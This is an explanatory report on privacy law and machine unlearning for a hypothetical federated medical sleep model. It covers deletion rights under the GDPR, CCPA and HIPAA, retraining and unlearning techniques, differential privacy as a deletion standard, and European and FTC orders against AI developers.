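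In January 2025 HHS proposed to end that distinction. Hospitals would also have to use multi-factor authentication, test their networks for weaknesses every year and obtain yearly written confirmation of their business associates' safeguards. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* calls the proposal the most significant revision in more than a decade and notes that it would require detailed technology inventories. Each hospital's inventory would have to include the federated training software.

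HHS has since moved the projected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) interprets the new date as a sign that HHS still means to finalise at least part of it. Clark Hill suggests that HHS may be narrowing the proposal. One reason could be an objection from makers of electronic health records, set out in the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

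HHS published a separate final revision of the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Hospitals then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July, with extra time to amend qualifying business associate agreements (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). They will have to answer patients' requests for their records within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible extension. The rule also covers free transfers to health apps that patients choose.

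Those transfers could affect the sleep project's privacy accounting. If a patient sends her hospital recordings to the sleep app, the same nights enter two organisations' training data, and her ε would be about 2.5. HIPAA no longer protects the copy the app company holds. The company could keep these copies from adding to her privacy loss by leaving imported hospital records out of training.

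## Handling deletion requests and unlawfully trained models

Suppose that, after training has finished, a patient of a French hospital and a user of the Californian sleep app both ask for their data to be deleted. Each organisation can delete its own recordings quickly because federated learning never created a central copy. The trained model is harder to deal with, and whether the two people have any rights over it depends mainly on whether it still contains personal data.

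### What each person can demand

The French patient can start by asking what the hospital did with her data. The hospital must give her a copy and tell her why it used the data and who received it. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, recommends that when nobody can tell whether a model memorised someone's data, the person should be told that it may have.

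Her right to erasure under the GDPR depends on the hospital's lawful ground for using her data. If the hospital relied on her consent, she can withdraw it, and the hospital must then erase the training copy of her recordings unless it has another lawful ground to keep them. Training done before she withdrew remains lawful. If the hospital relied on legitimate interest or a public task, it must erase the copy if she successfully objects. Researchers can refuse erasure that would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one patient's recordings from a set of 10,000 patients would hardly do that, so this exception is more useful for defending a finished model than for keeping her recordings.

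The app user can ask the app company to delete the information it collected from her. The company must pass her request to the coordinating company, whether the coordinator is a service provider or a buyer. The CCPA regulations let a business comply by de-identifying the information instead of erasing it.

HIPAA gives patients of the two Californian hospitals no right to deletion, but they can see their records, ask for corrections and revoke an authorisation.

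| | EU hospital patient | App user | Californian hospital patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to deletion | Yes, on grounds the GDPR lists | Yes, for information collected from the user | None under HIPAA |
| Time to respond | One month, or three if the request is complex | 45 days, or 90 with notice | – |
| Common reasons to refuse | A legal duty to keep the data; research | A legal duty; security; internal uses that users expect | – |
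| Who else must hear of it | Everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Service providers, and buyers with a similar exception | – |

French hospitals generally have to keep a patient's care record for 20 years after the last visit, so a deletion request usually removes only the copy prepared for training.

### What remains after the record has gone

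The hospital also has to look for traces of her record outside the training folder. With secure aggregation, the coordinator has no individual updates that might contain it. The signed logs that each organisation keeps for tracing poisoned data are harder to handle. The organisations should keep these logs only for a short period, or log only a digital fingerprint of each update.

If the model is not anonymous, CNIL considers that the rights of access, erasure and objection apply to it too. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm its disclosure could cause against the developer's costs. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that describes public figures accurately. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining is so expensive. In another, a model's answers include details of a man's insurance claim, and the developer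 must propose a solution.

The sleep company would struggle to refuse on grounds of cost, since its model is small and its data concerns health. CNIL also warns that, as the techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

### Retraining from scratch

Retraining without the patient's record is the surest method. For the sleep model, this takes only about 28 hours, at ten seconds for each of 10,000 rounds. But all six organisations have to take part again, the company has to test the new version and perhaps have the certifier approve it, and every hospital that bought the old version has to replace it. CNIL suggests a contract that obliges buyers to use only an up-to-date version. It accepts periodic retraining that handles several requests together, but the deadline of one month, or three months for complex cases, still applies.

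Retraining weakens the privacy guarantee for people whose data stays in the training set. Each new version uses their data again, so their ε rises from 1.26 for one version to about 1.8 for two, or 2.5 if the two values are added. Twelve versions in a year would bring it to about 4.6.

Anyone who has both the old and new versions of a model can also compare them to try to recover the deleted data. Suppose a simple model stores only the average blood pressure of 1,000 patients, which is 130.01. After one deletion, the average of the remaining 999 is 130.00. The deleted patient's blood pressure was 130.01 × 1,000 − 130.00 × 999 = 140. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) applies the same idea to real models and reconstructs deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression, one of the simplest kinds. So a person who asks for deletion can end up more exposed. Adding noise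 to both versions prevents this, which is a good reason to use differential privacy even in a project that plans to retrain.

### Retraining only the affected part

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which takes less computation than retraining the whole model after a deletion. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote or average. Each person's data is in one shard, so a deletion requires retraining only one model.

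With S shards and K requests handled together, the average share of the data to retrain on is about:

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, one request means retraining on 5% of the data, ten requests on 40%, and sixty on 95%, so the method helps only when few people request deletion. With slicing, the developer adds each shard's data in stages, saves the model before each stage, and restarts from the last version not trained on the deleted record. On average, this cuts the remaining retraining by up to a third.

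Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. Unlearning was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a pretrained model cut that accuracy loss to about two points.

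Using each of the six organisations as a shard would mean training six separate models, which would give up the benefit of learning together. They could instead train 20 federated models, each on 500 people from every organisation. With the same 1% sampling rate, a batch would then have 30 people instead of 600, and the noise that keeps ε at 1.26 would be 20 times larger relative to the average gradient. For a model that takes a day to retrain, SISA isn't worth the extra noise.

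### Approximate unlearning and output filters

Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model to undo the effect of the deleted data without retraining it from scratch. A common version briefly trains the model to increase its error on that data. It is fast, but recent tests suggest that it often hides information without removing it.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught language models the invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 fictional people. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of these details. One method worked by making the right answer unlikely, so a model asked for a postcode produced nonsense. But the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcodes by picking the least likely letter or digit at each position.

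Another method had trained the model to refuse to answer. When the researchers made it choose among plausible birth years, its average error fell from 82% of the maximum to 3%. The fifth method held up better, although a wider search was still more accurate than random guessing. The researchers recovered nothing comparable from a model retrained without the deleted details.

The postcode test covered only five people, and the researchers had the model's parameters, as a buyer of the sleep software would. Hu and colleagues describe their attacks as simple and far from optimal.

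Further training can also restore unlearned information by accident. *DurableUn* (2026) reports that 50 steps of training on unrelated public text raised one model's score on the data it was meant to have forgotten from 0.028 to 0.436. Scores for two other methods rose from 0.011 to 0.222 and from 0.037 to 0.113, while the score for the paper's own method fell from 0.040 to zero. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports that harmless further training tends to bring forgotten content back. A hospital that adapts the sleep model to its own patients would be doing that kind of training. These experiments used language models, so the figures do not transfer to a small medical network, but a developer cannot prove erasure by showing that the model no longer gives the old answer.

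Output filters block or mask personal data in a system's answers without erasing it from the model. CNIL accepts them when retraining is disproportionate or still pending, if they are effective and hard to circumvent. It prefers general rules against producing personal data to a list of people who objected, because gaps in the system's answers can reveal who is on the list. A filter would not help with the sleep model, which outputs only a risk score and whose buyers may hold the parameters.

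### Unlearning in a federated project

The coordinator has no patient records, so it cannot retrain or correct the model alone. It has to rely on stored updates or estimates of a participant's influence. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) warns that these methods may leave part of that influence in the model.

FedEraser keeps past updates and uses them to rebuild the model without the participant who left. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, 2026) reports that it runs up to four times as fast as retraining. In the paper's simulation with 100 participants, retraining took up to 2,706 seconds, on chest X-rays, and FedEraser took 517 to 1,434 seconds depending on the dataset. A method that adds noise to hide the departed participant's remaining influence lost about 7.4% in accuracy on average. The paper's own method, which adds more noise to the layers that participant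 affected most, lost less accuracy and ran two to three times as fast as retraining.

These methods remove everything a participant contributed, so they suit a hospital that leaves the project but not an individual patient who asks for deletion. They also need each participant's separate updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. A project that stored these updates for future deletions would be keeping a large collection of personal data.

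The patient also cannot easily check that the coordinator did what it promised. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of proving it. Testing the model takes little computation, but a dishonest coordinator can fake the results. Cryptographic proofs are strong but slow for large models. Trusted execution environments are faster but have little memory, which would matter less for the sleep model. The simplest evidence here would be the hospitals' own logs, showing that all six took part in a new training run without the patient's record.

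### Whether a private model needs any change

If differential privacy ensures that one patient hardly affects the model, the company could argue that there is nothing to unlearn. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) describes this approach as making the model private, then resolving deletion requests by ignoring them.

The argument has a formal basis. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, use a definition under which unlearning succeeds if, for every set S of possible models,

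Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained without the person ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. This is almost the definition of differential privacy. A model trained with an ε of 1.26 therefore meets it for any one patient with no change at all. Leaving the model alone also avoids creating a second version to compare with the first. That is a real advantage, because *Forget Unlearning* (2022) shows that some algorithms meet such a definition and still reveal the deleted data over several releases.

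Bourtoule and colleagues reject the argument that differential privacy makes unlearning unnecessary, because each person's data still has a small influence on the model. Setting ε to zero would remove that influence, but the model would then learn nothing from anyone's data.

The argument also weakens as more people request deletion, because the company has to show that its unchanged model resembles one trained without any of their data. For k people, the guarantee's ε is k × 1.26, and δ grows faster than ε.

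| People who ask | ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 3.5 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 545 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 297,000 | Above 1, so no guarantee |

The Gaussian approximation gives tighter limits but the same trend. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an attacker could detect the presence of a group of ten patients in up to about 57% of cases, compared with 1.9% for one patient.

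*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats differential privacy as a deletion standard only if its parameters cover all the deleted people as a group. The developer has to choose the size of that group before training. Covering 60 people at a joint ε of 1.26 would take about 60 times as much noise, which would make the sleep model useless.

Huang and Canonne prove how many deletions are possible for a simpler class of models, if the developer stores nothing about the training data except the model. The number is at most proportional to

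n × ε × α / √(d × log(1/δ))

where n is the number of people, α the accepted loss of accuracy and d the number of parameters. Twice as many people allow twice as many deletions, while a hundred times as many parameters allow only a tenth as many. Neural networks fall outside the proof.

No data protection authority appears to have accepted this argument as an answer to an erasure request. CNIL names retraining and filters as the two main techniques for handling these requests. The EDPB mentions unlearning among the measures that can help a developer, but treats differential privacy as evidence on whether the model is anonymous, which is a separate question. Neither the GDPR nor the CCPA has an exception for personal data that had little influence on the model.

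The company would do better to argue that the model is anonymous, because the right to erasure does not apply to anonymous models. That argument does not weaken as more patients request deletion, because each patient's own ε stays at 1.26. CNIL urges developers to make their models anonymous because the remedies for other models are unsatisfactory. In California, the company would likewise have nothing to delete if the model passed the test for de-identified data. With an ε of 8, the company could not count on the model being anonymous or de-identified and should plan to retrain.

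### When the training itself was unlawful

If a hospital had no lawful ground for training, the violation affects all 10,000 of its patients, and the data protection authority can order erasure even if none of them asks. According to the EDPB, the authority can also impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset. If that part can't be separated, it may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate to the risk, the gravity of the breach and the amount of data, and the authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

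The EDPB's 2024 opinion separates three scenarios for the later use of such a model.

| Scenario | Effect on later use | Example in the sleep project |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps using a model that contains personal data | Decided case by case; the breach counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interest | The company hosts a model trained without noise |
| Someone else uses a model that contains personal data | The user must have made an appropriate check that the training was lawful | A hospital buys that model |
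| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to the model, so the breach should not affect its use | The model has an ε of 1.26 per person |

A hospital that buys the software should ask where the training data came from and whether any court or authority has found a breach. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that it complies with EU data protection law. The EDPB says authorities may take that declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive.

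Differential privacy has its greatest legal value in the third scenario, which also gives developers a reason to train first and worry about lawfulness later. The EDPB limits that incentive by noting that authorities can still act against the original training. Their powers include ordering deletion of the model, but the opinion does not explain when they could use these powers against a model that is already anonymous. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids using data processed in breach of the rules.

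### European orders against AI developers

In the best-known order, announced in December 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante also ordered a public awareness campaign, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026).

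The Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026, a year after suspending it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says the ruling overturned the substance of the decision. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, says the court decided only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches. The second account matters more to developers because it means that no court has approved OpenAI's training. OpenAI had opened its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, and cross-border cases are normally led by the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment.

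According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, this was Europe's only fine over generative AI, and it no longer stands. That count omits the €5 million fine the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika.

Authorities have gone further against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search service from photographs it collected from the web. Between 2022 and 2024 the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities fined it about €90 million in total, and several ordered it to delete people's data. Clearview has no EU office and disputes their jurisdiction. The sleep company has no EU office either, so an authority would probably pursue the hospitals first, because it can enforce its orders against them.

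### Model deletion in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required deletion of models more directly. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, but kept them. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete those photos and all the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC included similar terms in settlements with WW International in 2022, over a weight-loss app for children, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

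In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in breach of OkCupid's own privacy policy. OkCupid settled with the FTC in late March 2026 without a financial penalty. Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). But it certified in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them, according to a Reuters story in The Star, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

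The Everalbum order applied to models because of how the company had made them, regardless of what data the models retained. Differential privacy would therefore not have been a defence, although it might allow a model to stay in use under the EDPB's third scenario. The companies agreed to these terms in settlements, so the cases are weak evidence of what a court would order after a trial.

The sleep project's weak point is the app company's privacy notice. If the company broke its promises to users, the FTC could seek deletion of a model that five hospitals also helped to train. The six organisations should agree in advance who pays for a new training run if one of them must be left out. They should also keep the software, settings and data preparation rules needed to repeat the training without that member.
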